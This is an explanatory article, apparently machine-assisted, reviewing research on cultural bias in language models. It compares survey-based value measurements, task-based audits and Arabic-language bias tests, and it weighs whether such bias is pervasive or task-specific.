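# Is cultural bias in language models task-specific or pervasive?

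## What the question asks and how it could be answered

Large language models are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which people use in dozens of languages. A model is culturally biased if its answers systematically favour the values, facts, names or viewpoint of some cultures over others. Researchers have found such bias in many models, but they disagree on whether it is a set of separate faults, each tied to one task, or a general pattern in what models have learned.

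Gareth Barkin, an anthropologist who studies Indonesia, wrote in Asia Times about a friend who asked ChatGPT, in Indonesian, how to handle a family dispute. ChatGPT replied in flawless Indonesian, advising him to put his own preferences first, speak directly, and consider cutting off relatives who did not respect his boundaries. That advice rests on American assumptions and fits poorly in Indonesia, where families tend to look for consensus.

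Barkin then questioned ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini himself. One of his terms was *malu*, which dictionaries translate as "shame" but which also means an awareness of one's place among other people, for instance when speaking out of turn in front of elders. When he asked the models to define the word, their definitions included this social side. When he gave them a scenario that used the word, all three treated *malu* as a private emotion. The same model can therefore define a concept correctly and still misread it in a scenario. These examples illustrate the bias but don't measure how common it is, because one expert chose them in one language.

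### Kinds of cultural bias

The family advice shows bias in the *values* a model expresses. Researchers often measure this against the World Values Survey (WVS), a repeated international survey of what people believe and want. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) put ten personal dilemmas to GPT-5.4, a Claude model and a Gemini model, covering ten countries and seven languages, and scored 840 responses against the survey. On average, the answers were more individualist than the people of the country concerned, with the largest gap for Nigeria. The answers for Japan were less individualist than its people. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) counts a model as US-centric when its answers match American survey responses better than those from places where the language being used is native. These two measures can give different results, since a model may be too individualist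 for Nigeria without being close to the United States.

Bias in the facts a model can supply is a separate issue. CulturalBench tests this knowledge with 1,696 human-written questions on food, festivals, etiquette and similar topics in 45 regions. Plum, Lutgen and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning*, report that people get about 92% right, while leading models of GPT-4's generation got roughly 30% to 60% on the hardest version and did worst on regions with little training text. Such a gap does not necessarily mean that a model leans toward another culture, because it can lack facts about Zimbabwe without substituting American ones.

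A model's *default* is the country or culture it assumes when the request names none. *Camellia* (2025) compared the probabilities models assigned to Asian and Western entities as fillers for a gap in a sentence, in several Asian languages. The preference for Western entities was stronger when the sentence gave no cultural cue.

*Stereotypes* can appear in the details a model selects, even when the request names the culture and the facts are true. *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (2026) cites an earlier finding that models use the word "traditional" for non-Western cultures far more often than for Western ones.

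Finally, a model can write from the *viewpoint* of an insider or an outsider. *InsideOut* (Wan, Chen and Chang, 2025) used 4,000 prompts to have five models write scripts in which a reporter interviews local people in ten countries. Another model judged whether each reporter sounded like an insider. In GPT-4o's scripts, the reporter sounded like an outsider 6.5% of the time for the United States and 72.5% for Papua New Guinea, averaging about 58% across the nine countries other than the US. The other four were small open models, and all five date from 2024 or earlier. The models did not always agree. For India, the rate was 51% for GPT-4o and 19% for the Qwen model.

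A task is what someone asks the model to do, and a domain is the subject matter. A kind of bias is distinct from both. *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of testing a model's knowledge of kosher rules, either by asking which foods they forbid or by asking for a kosher recipe and checking it for pork. The task changes, but the fact and the domain stay the same. Few studies make comparisons across cultural abilities. *CultureMINE* reviews 378 papers and sorts the abilities they studied into nine groups, such as translation, factual knowledge and agreement with surveys. Of the papers that tried to improve a system, 82% targeted exactly one group, as did 94% of those that proposed a way to evaluate a system. Most of this literature was therefore not designed to answer whether bias is general.

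### Country and language as stand-ins for culture

Culture cannot be measured directly, so studies use proxies. In the same survey, language was the main proxy in 72.8% of papers and a country or region in 22.2%. An earlier count, *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024), found that 37 of 90 studies used region, 35 used language and 17 used both.

Countries are a reasonable unit to use because schools, laws and media mostly follow national borders, and surveys report their results by country. But *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) found that about 80% of the variation in cultural values lies within countries. It pooled 558 studies that used the Hofstede dimensions, a set of scales such as individualism against collectivism. On that figure, two people from the same country differ, on average, nearly as much as two people from different countries.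 Some borders never followed culture. Britain made modern Nigeria in 1914, for example, by merging two colonies for administrative convenience.

A model that matches a national average may match few of the nation's people. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) points out that the usual measures compare only averages, so they cannot distinguish a model that reproduces a population's range of opinion from one that always answers like a typical citizen. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) found that when a model is told to answer for a culture, its answers are closer to those of some subgroups than others, and that the closer subgroups vary from community to community.

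*Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) states its working assumption that a language can stand for its dominant culture, but also gives cases that don't fit this assumption well. French is used in Senegal as well as France, and Egyptians may write online in English.

Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, object to the whole approach. They argue that people make culture as they interact, and that one person moves between several cultural roles. They also argue that mining the web for statements of the form "in this group, people believe that" mostly collects writers' stereotypes of those groups. If they are right, a higher score on cultural facts could partly reflect more stereotyping.

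This matters for judging whether bias carries over between tasks. If a model does well on a test that names the country but badly on one that only switches the language of the request, the difference may come from the stand-in for culture rather than the task. The opposite error is also possible, because two tests that rely on the same national averages share any flaws in those averages, which can make bias seem to carry over when it does not.

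### How a model is built

Developers build a language model in stages, and bias could enter at any of them. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment (a *token*) across an enormous body of text, which produces a *base model*. Much of that text is English. Barkin puts the share at about 89.7% for Meta's Llama 2 and about 95% for Llama 3. A base model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains it further on example requests paired with model answers. Developers then usually train it using people's preferences between answers, or rewards for good ones. All training after pretraining, including SFT, is called *post-training*.

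Inside the model, each token becomes a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, write the step at layer $j$ for the token in position $i$ as

$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + g^{(j)}\left(h_1^{(j-1)}, \dots, h_i^{(j-1)}\right)$$

Here $h_i^{(j)}$ is the list of numbers for token $i$ after layer $j$, and $g^{(j)}$ is what the layer adds, computed from that token and all earlier ones. The model turns the last token's list after the final layer into a probability for every possible next token. These lists, called the model's *representations*, encode what it has read and what it is about to produce. A researcher can overwrite a representation or add numbers to it and see how this affects the answer.

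### Three positions

Barkin holds that the bias is pervasive. He uses the term "epistemological persistence" for the way answers keep an American worldview even when their language changes. Plum and colleagues reach a related conclusion from a literature review. They want developers to treat cultural reasoning, the ability to recognise and apply local norms, as a foundational capability alongside factual accuracy. Neither work shows that the various faults share a single cause, and one would also see a long list of faults if each had its own cause.

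By contrast, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, doubt that current surveys of models reveal a stable cultural leaning. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three other models of that period, and found that answers shifted with the format of the question and that agreement on a few cultural dimensions poorly predicted agreement on the rest. The second finding comes from comparing parts of one survey, not different tasks, and the human data showed the same pattern. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment*, argue that training on broad survey values transfers badly to tasks such as detecting offensive language, so each task needs its own cultural data.

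A third position separates what a model has learned from what it uses. Veselovsky and colleagues give the example of pumpkins, which are mostly green in Japan. GPT-4o answered orange when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but green when asked about pumpkins in Japan. On this view, the same cultural knowledge is available across tasks, and the wording and type of the request determine whether the model uses it. Barkin's *malu* example fits this position at least as well as it fits his own.

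### Four tests

The positions are easier to compare once they predict something.

| Test | Bias is pervasive | Bias is task-specific | Knowledge is shared, use depends on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does bias keep its direction across tasks and domains? | Yes, nearly everywhere | No regular pattern | Yes where the request names no culture; much less where it names one |
| Does a model's score on one task predict its score on another? | Yes | Hardly | Yes between tasks that signal the culture in the same way |
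| Does changing one internal component change several tasks? | Yes | No, only one | Yes, by amounts that differ between tasks |
| Does a remedy for one task help others? | Yes | No | Yes if it brings out knowledge the model already has |

Each test can mislead. Testing direction requires changing the task or domain, because agreement among many models on one survey is not enough. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) found that American, European, Chinese and Saudi–Chinese models were all close to Western populations on a ten-question survey in English, and attributed this more to the survey than to training data. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* did change the domain, and found that the individualist tilt grew in dilemmas about marriage and gender roles but reversed in dilemmas about authority at work.

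Scores on different tasks can rise and fall together simply because stronger models do better at most things, so a study has to account for general ability. Random error in the scores has the opposite effect and hides real links between tasks. An internal edit that damages the model will shift results on many tasks at once, so researchers need to check that unrelated abilities remain intact.

A remedy's failure on other tasks is evidence that bias is task-specific only if the remedy works on the task it was made for. This is one reason to separate how pervasive a bias is from how hard it is to fix. If most errors came from a habit of assuming the user is American, the bias would be pervasive, but one instruction or one small internal change might remove most of it. A hundred unrelated gaps in a hundred countries would make the bias task-specific, yet each gap might remain until someone collected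 the missing data. A large bias isn't necessarily hard to reduce either. Wan and colleagues measured a large gap between the United States and the other nine countries, but having a Llama model criticise and rewrite its own scripts cut the gap by about 90% on that task.

### A toy example

The direction test and the score test are easy to confuse, and they can give opposite answers. The invented numbers below show how far, in points, each of three models leans towards American answers, with zero meaning no lean.

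| Invented scores | Survey task | Family-advice task |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 55 |
| Model B | 50 | 40 |
| Model C | 60 | 55 |

All six scores are positive, so every model leans American on both tasks. Both columns average 50. Measured from that average, the survey scores are −10, 0 and +10, and the advice scores are +5, −10 and +5. Multiplying each pair and adding the products gives −50 + 0 + 50 = 0, so the correlation is zero. Knowing that Model C has the worst survey score doesn't help someone predict whether its advice is worse than Model A's, though they could still safely predict that the advice leans American.

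It helps to write the bias of model $m$ on task $t$ as

$$b_{m,t} = \mu + a_m + e_{m,t}$$

where $\mu$ is the lean that all models share, $a_m$ is how far model $m$ departs from it on every task, and $e_{m,t}$ is whatever is peculiar to that model on that task. If these departures are independent, and the peculiar part varies equally on both tasks, the expected correlation between tasks is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(a)}{\mathrm{Var}(a) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

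The correlation does not depend on the shared lean $\mu$. If developers train their models on much the same web text, $a_m$ may hardly vary from model to model, and scores will correlate weakly however strong the common bias is. Conversely, if the three models had scored −30, −20 and −10 on another task, those scores would correlate perfectly with the survey scores despite leaning the opposite way.

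## Survey scores of cultural values and their reliability

The example above assumed that each model has a cultural lean and that a survey can measure it. Most scores of a model's cultural values come from giving it a questionnaire that social scientists wrote for people. These scores depend partly on the model and partly on the questionnaire, its layout and the instructions given with it.

### From a questionnaire to a point on a map

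Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, placed OpenAI's GPT models on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which political scientists use to compare countries. The study eventually covered five models, released between 2020 and 2024. One axis of the map runs from survival values, which prioritize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance of minorities and support for gender equality. The other runs from traditional to secular values. A country's position depends on people's answers to ten survey questions, on topics such as trust in other people, respect for authority, the importance of God, abortion and national pride.

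The researchers first rebuilt the map from human data. They joined the WVS to a similar European survey, which gave 393,536 responses from 112 countries. For each question they subtracted the average answer and divided by the standard deviation, so that all ten answers were on a common scale. Principal component analysis then found the two weighted sums of the answers that account for the most variation between people. If $z_q$ is the standardised answer to question $q$, and $u_q$ and $v_q$ are the weights in the two sums, a respondent's coordinates are

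$$x = 1.81\sum_q u_q z_q + 0.38, \qquad y = 1.61\sum_q v_q z_q - 0.01$$

Each country's point is an average over its respondents. Five countries lacked valid answers to at least one question, which left 107. The two sums account for 39% of the variation in the answers, so two models can have the same point and still answer many questions differently.

The researchers then told each model to answer as "an average human being", without naming a country. Nine other versions of the instruction used near-synonyms, such as "a typical person" or "a world citizen". GPT-3 got only the first version, because OpenAI had withdrawn the model before the other versions were ready. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero, so that each model would nearly always give its most probable answer. They standardised the answers with the human averages, applied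 the human weights, and averaged the points from the ten wordings. The table shows the nearest and farthest countries for four of the five models.

| Model | Nearest country (distance) | Farthest country (distance) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Sweden (0.24) | Jordan (5.14) |
| GPT-4 | Australia (0.86) | Jordan (4.19) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Netherlands (0.21) | Jordan (4.34) |
| GPT-4o | Finland (0.20) | Jordan (4.10) |

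All five models scored on the self-expression side, near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Their scores varied more on the secular-traditional axis. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o were more secular, GPT-4 Turbo was more traditional, and the other two were close to the world average. For most countries, naming the country in the instruction brought the scores of the three GPT-4 models closer to that country's.

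An accurate portrait of the average person would sit near the middle of the map, so the test measures a model's picture of that person. Tao and colleagues suggest that the tilt could come from the English prompts, the training text or the values of an American development team, but their design can't separate these causes. They also warn that a model's survey answers may not predict how it behaves in ordinary use. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests on models, reports that the values measured by questionnaires often differ from those expressed in open-ended conversation.

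The other common instrument is Hofstede's Values Survey Module, which has 24 questions with five possible answers each. Four questions feed each of its six scales. The formula for individualism is

$$\mathrm{IDV} = 35\,(m_4 - m_1) + 35\,(m_9 - m_6) + C$$

where $m_q$ is the average answer to question $q$ and $C$ is a constant. For a country, each $m_q$ averages many people, so one person's change of mind hardly matters. For a model that gives the same answer every time, moving one step on one question shifts the score by 35 points.

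Some questions also make little sense for a machine. In *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024) gave the questionnaire to six open models from the Llama 2, Qwen and Mixtral families. Two of its questions are about the respondent's health, and the researchers entered the neutral answer for both. The formula for uncertainty avoidance subtracts one of these answers from the other, so they cancel out. The models' scores on that scale therefore depend on two questions instead of four.

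Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, used the same questionnaire on ten models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V2.5 and three sizes of Qwen2.5. They asked each model to answer as an average person from each of 20 countries, in 20 languages. The answers bunched near the middle of most scales whichever country the prompt named. This made India look like the best match because its real scores lie close to the world average. To correct for this, the researchers divided each country's distance from the world average by the models' distance from that country. A ratio above 1 means the models' answers were closer to the country's real scores than the world average was. The United States scored 1.99 and Germany 1.13, and 15 of the 20 countries fell below 1. The Chinese-made models matched the United States better than they matched China.

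Researchers still give such surveys to newer models. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026), for instance, put 101 WVS questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Checks on reliability are rarer. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) reviewed fourteen instruments for measuring values in models and found reliability statistics for only three.

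### Changing the layout but not the question

Khan and colleagues tested whether models' answers stay the same when only the presentation of a question changes. They took 180 questions with complete data for 15 countries from a collection that combines the WVS with Pew surveys. One question, "How important is religion in your life?", had four possible answers, and some versions listed "very important" first while others started with "not at all important". The versions also varied in whether the model had to reply with the number of its choice or with the text. They gave these versions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large.

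On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114. Changing the layout often shifted a model's answers by more than this. Four evenly spaced answers are 0.333 apart, so moving one step in the same direction on about a third of the questions shifts a model's average by 0.114. The reported effects may be too small, because the paper's formula multiplies each average by its share of the answers before subtracting, which halves the difference when the two groups are the same size.

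They also looked for cultural preferences in a task that never mentions values. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters for technology jobs in pairs with opposite tones, such as individualist and collectivist. There were 100 pairs for each of the six Hofstede dimensions, or 600 in all. The models then rated the letters, and the researchers varied four things:

- whether the model compared the two letters or rated each one separately
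- whether it had to give reasons before its rating
- whether the rating scale had four, five or six points
- whether the prompt cast it as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach

Testing four changes on six dimensions gave 24 comparisons, 13 of which showed a difference that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. Asking for reasons had the largest effect, moving the preference between long-term and short-term letters by 0.770 on a scale from −1 to 1. Preferences about power distance (acceptance of hierarchy) were much steadier. Only the length of the rating scale had a statistically clear effect on them, a small one of 0.046.

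Some of these changes are less neutral than they look. The prompt says the hiring manager works for "an organization focused on improvement and progress", but it gives no such description for the other two roles. That phrase could favour a letter about long-term goals, and changing the role had its largest effect on that dimension. Reversing a list of answers is a cleaner test because it adds no information.

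The answer options can also determine whether a survey produces a ranking. Mazeika and colleagues used questions that forced GPT-4o to choose between two outcomes, and reported that it values human lives differently by nationality. Khan and colleagues later asked GPT-4o whether it would rather save a person from one country or another, for every pair among 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, some countries ranked above others. When they added a fifth option for "no preference", GPT-4o chose it every time, and every country scored exactly 0.50. The forced ranking is therefore not enough on its own to describe the model. GPT-4o may still favor some countries, however, since post-training may have taught it to pick the neutral answer whenever there is one.

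Scores can also depend on how researchers draw answers from the model. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, gave 143 WVS questions to four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and measured the mean squared difference between each model's answers and national averages. Between real countries, this difference ranged from 0.009 (the United States and the United Kingdom) to 0.069 (Germany and Iran). A Mistral model that explained its reasoning differed from the United States by 0.022 when Libovický sampled many responses, but by 0.188 when it gave only its most probable response, far more than Germany differs from Iran. A single response is a poor match for a population average, and both Tao's and Khan's teams ran their main surveys at temperature zero. Libovický tested only small models, and the effect may differ in larger ones.

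A model can also match a country's average answers without matching the correlations between them. For example, a person who wants religion to play a larger part in society may also hold particular views on working mothers. Libovický compared these correlations across all pairs of questions. The Mistral setting with the best averages was 1.62 away from the American pattern, while the real countries were between 0.64 and 0.95 apart. The pattern also depends on the prompt. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, found a strikingly human-like structure of values under one method of prompting but not under others.

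One likely source of such errors is models' habit of choosing the same part of the scale whatever the statement. Didenko and colleagues describe work by Meyer and colleagues on 56 models and 29 psychological questionnaires, many of which include both a statement and its opposite. People who agree with one tend to disagree with the other (correlations of −0.69 to −0.82). But models that agreed more with a statement also tended to agree more with its opposite (0.61 to 0.81). On a questionnaire whose statements all point the same way, this habit would look like a value.

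### Predicting some values from others

A survey covers only some values, so its users often assume that the rest follow the same pattern. Khan and colleagues tested this assumption on 65 countries' scores from the Hofstede questionnaire. They used a clustering algorithm to group countries with similar scores on all six dimensions. Then they repeated the grouping with every smaller set of dimensions and checked how well the new groups matched the originals.

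Their measure of agreement was the adjusted Rand index, which looks at every possible pair of countries:

$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{S - E}{M - E}$$

Here $S$ is the number of pairs that share a group in both groupings, $E$ is the number expected by chance, and $M$ is the average number of pairs that share a group in each grouping. Suppose five countries fall into ABC and DE on six dimensions, but into AB and CDE on two. Each grouping puts four of the ten possible pairs in the same group, and two of those pairs, AB and DE, are common to both. Chance would give $4 \times 4 / 10 = 1.6$ shared pairs, so the index is $(2 - 1.6)/(4 - 1.6) \approx 0.17$. Identical groupings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

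Agreement was close to chance with few dimensions and passed 0.8 once most were included. The researchers conclude from this that alignment on a few issues is weak evidence of alignment on others.

The human data limit what this test can show about models, because a model that reproduced every country perfectly would also fail it. Real countries followed the same curve as the models, with agreement near chance for small sets and above 0.8 for large ones, where the model data agreed slightly better. Hofstede's dimensions are only partly related among people, so a country's individualism is a weak predictor of its indulgence.

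The rise to 0.8 is also partly automatic, because the reference grouping uses all six dimensions, including the ones under test. A set of five dimensions therefore shares most of its data with the grouping it is compared with. Predicting only the dimensions left out would be a fairer test.

The model data also do not describe any single model. To save computing time, the researchers divided the 65 countries among the five models, 13 to each, and told each model to answer as a typical person from the country in question. Some groups may therefore reflect which model supplied the answers. The data do not include the answers each model gives by default, when it is not assigned a country, and claims of pervasive Western bias are about those default answers.

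### Steering a model towards a country

In their third experiment, Khan and colleagues used the same 180 questions and 15 countries and asked the models to answer as a person from each country. They divided the average distance between model and human answers by the average distance between countries. A ratio above 1 means that, on average, the models' answers were further from a country's human answers than other countries' answers were. The ratio was 6.14 with a prompt from earlier research and 1.94 with a prompt that software had optimised, using half of the questions and human answers as training data. Even the best single model had a ratio of 1.38 with the optimised prompt.

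The ratio fell from 6.14 to 1.94 with the same models, so about two-thirds of the original ratio came from the prompt and not from a lack of knowledge. Some of what remains may arise because a country's figure pools many people, while a model at temperature zero picks one option per question. The experiment shows that these prompts didn't produce accurate national answers, but it can't show how much the models know about each country.

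The researchers write that stability, extrapolation and steering may hold in particular circumstances, and that their work doesn't make cultural evaluations fundamentally invalid. They recommend registering methods before running a test, so that nobody can pick the format that gives the most striking answer.

### Noise and signal in twelve models

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, from August 2026, repeated Tao's map with 12 models and measured the error in each answer. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and nine small open models. The researchers wrote 30 versions of the instructions, combining ten descriptions of the respondent with a neutral, friendly or combative tone. They also repeated one version ten times to see how much the answers varied by chance. For model $m$ and question $q$, the noise-to-signal ratio is

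$$\mathrm{NSR}(m,q) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}(m,q) + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}(m,q)}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}(q)}$$

The ratio's numerator is the standard deviation from repeating a prompt plus the standard deviation from rewording it. The denominator is the standard deviation between the models' average answers. When the ratio is above 1, the noise in a model's answer is larger than the typical difference between models.

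Of 117 valid pairs of a model and a question, 49 (42%) exceeded the limit of 1, and the worst reached 5.56. Questions about abortion and national priorities were the least reliable. Larger, more expensive models were not necessarily more reliable. GPT-4o exceeded the limit on six of the ten questions, compared with two for GPT-4o mini. A model could also be unstable on a question that looked reliable overall. For example, when asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer from its original one in 25 of 29 rewordings.

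Changing only the tone moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.4 units on the map, a distance comparable to the gaps between countries. Qwen2.5 3B moved by at most 0.11 units. If a study gives each model one point and no margin of error, readers can't tell whether a model's position is stable or shifts with tone.

The "signal" at the bottom of the fraction measures differences between models, not between countries, so it leaves out the shared lean $\mu$ from the earlier example. Suppose every model rates homosexuality at 9 or 10 out of 10, and rewording the question typically moves an answer by a point. The ratio would be above 1 because the models hardly differ, yet all of them would still be far from a country whose average is 3. When the ratio is high, researchers can't reliably say which model leans further West, but they may still be able to detect a lean common to all of them.

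The common lean towards self-expression reappeared. With the neutral tone, all ten models that the researchers could place fell on that side of the axis, with an average score of 2.97. The standard deviation is about 1.47, so the standard error is about 0.46 if the models are treated as independent. They aren't fully independent, since three are versions of Qwen2.5 and two come from the same GPT family, but the average is more than six standard errors above zero. On average, the models scored even further towards self-expression with the friendly and combative tones.

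The study also tested whether training text explains the tilt, in which case models built for other cultures should move towards those cultures. The three versions of Qwen2.5, which a Chinese company trained on a lot of Chinese text, scored between 1.81 and 3.38 on the self-expression axis, with no steady trend by size. AceGPT, a model with extra training on Arabic, had no position because it refused to answer the question about pride in one's nationality. When the researchers filled in the middle answer for that question, only as an illustration, AceGPT landed near East Asian and Eastern European countries and not near any Middle Eastern ones.

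This is why the researchers attribute the tilt more to the survey than to training data, but their evidence doesn't establish which is responsible. All the prompts were in English, even for the Chinese and Arabic models, and a model could express different values in the language of its extra training. AceGPT's refusal isn't evidence against the influence of training data either, because a missing answer can't show a tilt in any direction.

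Refusals also cause problems. Llama 3.1 8B would not answer the questions about homosexuality and abortion in any version. These topics are among those that best distinguish cultures on the map, and they are also the ones that safety training is most likely to make a model avoid. Rewording a question to avoid a refusal can introduce new errors. When the researchers reworded the question about God for this reason, it became the noisiest of the ten, and restoring the original wording cut its median ratio from 1.45 to 0.95.

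### Why an average can survive noisy answers

Averaging many answers can reveal an overall tilt even when single answers are noisy. If the errors are independent and have standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $n$ answers has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, which is about a third of $\sigma$ for ten questions and about a thirteenth for 180. But no number of questions will average out an error that pushes every answer the same way, such as one caused by a tendency to choose the last option or by an English prompt that brings out American assumptions.

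Some studies find that models' answers are fairly stable. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, put 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics to GPT-4o and several open models. They compared answers to rewordings of a question, to related questions, to multiple-choice and open-ended versions, and to translations. The large models were reasonably consistent on all of these, and at least as consistent as 165 human participants. They were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving. The order of the options biased most of the smaller models' answers.

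The comparison with people may overstate the models' relative consistency. The researchers used the probability that a model gave to each answer, so a partial shift counted as a partial inconsistency. A person could pick only one answer, so any change counted in full. The human participants also saw only controversial American topics in English. Even so, the results are compatible with those of Khan and colleagues, who changed the layout but not the wording, because a model may treat two wordings as the same question and still change its answer depending on which option comes first.

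Zhong and colleagues found a similar split. Their models gave much the same answers when the prompt changed the respondent's nationality, age or sex, but the answers shifted when the options were reordered, and shifted more when the prompt was in Chinese instead of English. The consistency across nationalities is not clearly a strength, because a perfectly reliable and culturally accurate model would have changed its answers with the nationality.

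Concrete situations may give steadier results than abstract questions. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared five wordings of the same tasks. Scores on a values questionnaire varied by 9.3% of their average, while scores from decisions in everyday scenarios varied by 2.5%.

Didenko and colleagues also used scenarios, giving 224 of them to 20 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each scenario offers two reasonable courses of action, one of which is more secular or more in favour of personal freedom. The models chose the secular or freer option 80% of the time when judging someone else's behaviour, but 57% of the time when acting on a user's behalf. The ranking of the models was more stable than their scores, with an average rank correlation across the test's four roles of 0.65 for personal freedom and 0.35 for secular values, both above chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was first or second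 in every role, while some models in the middle moved by 9 to 14 places.

This supports broad comparisons between models at the extremes, but part of the stability could be an artefact of option order. The researchers kept the order fixed, and the secular or freer option came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where they could identify it automatically. A model that tends to pick the second option would rank high in every role without having any such values. The researchers also didn't test rewording, and they had no human scores for comparison, so the results don't show whether any model is close to a particular country.

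### What unreliable scores imply for each position

The map is weaker evidence of pervasive bias than it first appears. It shows that many models lean the same way on one short questionnaire, mostly in English, and this finding has been replicated. A model's exact position, such as GPT-4o's place beside Finland, is much less reliable. Several surveys of the same kind do not count as evidence from several tasks, because they can share the same errors caused by layout and language. The advice audit in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* is useful partly because it examines written advice instead of multiple-choice answers.

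The same faults don't help the view that bias is task-specific, because random error hides real links between tasks. If $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the shares of the variation in two sets of scores that reflect real differences between models, the expected correlation is roughly

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_A R_B}$$

When noise adds as much variance to each score as the real differences between models do, those differences account for $1/(1+1) = 0.5$ of the variance in each score. Two tasks with a perfect underlying correlation would then show a correlation of about 0.5, and a true correlation of 0.6 would look like 0.3. A weak correlation between a survey and another task is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also report the reliability of each test.

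The view that models share knowledge across tasks but use it selectively predicts that answers will change with cultural cues in the prompt, such as the name of a country. Reversing a list of options or adopting a combative tone adds no such cue, so if the answers change, that is a sign of measurement error and not of hidden cultural knowledge.

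## Does bias in one task predict bias in another?

In *Having Beer after Prayer?*, Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023) looked for cultural bias in four Arabic-language tasks. In the example that gave the paper its title, a model used an alcoholic drink to complete an Arabic sentence that mentioned Islamic prayer.

A study of this kind can support two claims, that the bias appears in many tasks and that its size in one task predicts its size in another. The first can be true while the second is false, as in the invented scores for Models A, B and C.

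### Swapping names into the same sentence

Naous and colleagues compared sentences that were identical except for one cultural item. They collected 20,368 Arab and Western items from the public database Wikidata and Arabic web pages. The items were of eight types, including personal names, dishes, drinks, clothes, cities and places of worship. They then took 628 sentences from Twitter and blanked out the item in each. In 250 of them, the rest of the sentence calls for an Arab item, for instance when the writer is praising their own Arab cooking. Either an Arab or a Western item would suit the other 378.

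To test *story writing*, the researchers asked chat models for stories about characters with Arab or Western names. For each adjective, they divided its odds of appearing in the Western stories by its odds in the Arab stories, then examined the 50 adjectives with the highest ratios and the 50 with the lowest. "Poor" was more typical of the Arab stories across models, and many of these stories began with the character being born into a poor and modest family. "Wealthy" was more typical of stories about Western men, but not of stories about Western women.

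*Name recognition* means finding and labelling the people and places in a text. The researchers made 5,700 test sentences by filling the blanks with Arab or Western names. They scored the models with F1, which combines the share of real names a model finds with the share of its answers that are correct. Most models did better on Western names. The gap reached 20 points out of 100 for cities and was about 5 points for personal names.

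For *sentiment labelling*, the models judged whether each sentence was positive, negative or neutral, using about 12,000 sentences for each culture. Overall F1 scores hardly differed between the cultures, but nearly all the models produced more false negatives on sentences with Arab items. The researchers interpret this as a false association between Arab items and negative feeling. False positives showed no clear pattern.

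*Gap filling* gives each model a single score. Let $a_1, \dots, a_N$ be Arab items, $b_1, \dots, b_M$ Western items of the same type, and $P(x)$ the probability that the model gives to $x$ as the filler. The Cultural Bias Score is the percentage of all Arab–Western pairs in which the Western item is more probable:

$$\mathrm{CBS} = \frac{100}{N M} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\left[P(b_j) > P(a_i)\right]$$

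Two Arab and two Western dishes make four Arab-Western pairs, and a model that prefers the Western dish in three of them scores 75%. A score of 50% means no overall preference. A competent Arabic speaker would score close to zero when the sentence calls for an Arab item.

| Model | Main training languages | Score in Arab contexts | Score in neutral contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AraGPT2 (large) | Arabic only | 45.5% | 46.1% |
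| MARBERT | Arabic only | 49.3% | 50.2% |
| CAMeLBERT | Arabic only | 57.1% | 60.3% |
| JAIS | Arabic and English | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| XLM-R (large) | Many | 54.0% | 55.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | Many | 62.5% | 60.9% |
| BLOOM | Many | 63.5% | 61.7% |

In Arab contexts, the Arabic-only models scored between 45.5% and 57.1%, averaging 50.8%, while the other models averaged 54.8%. "Western bias" is a fair description of GPT-3.5 and BLOOM, but several of the Arabic-only models had no preference either way and failed to use the context. Training on Arabic alone didn't prevent this, perhaps because much Arabic text is about Western topics.

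### What the Arabic results say about each claim

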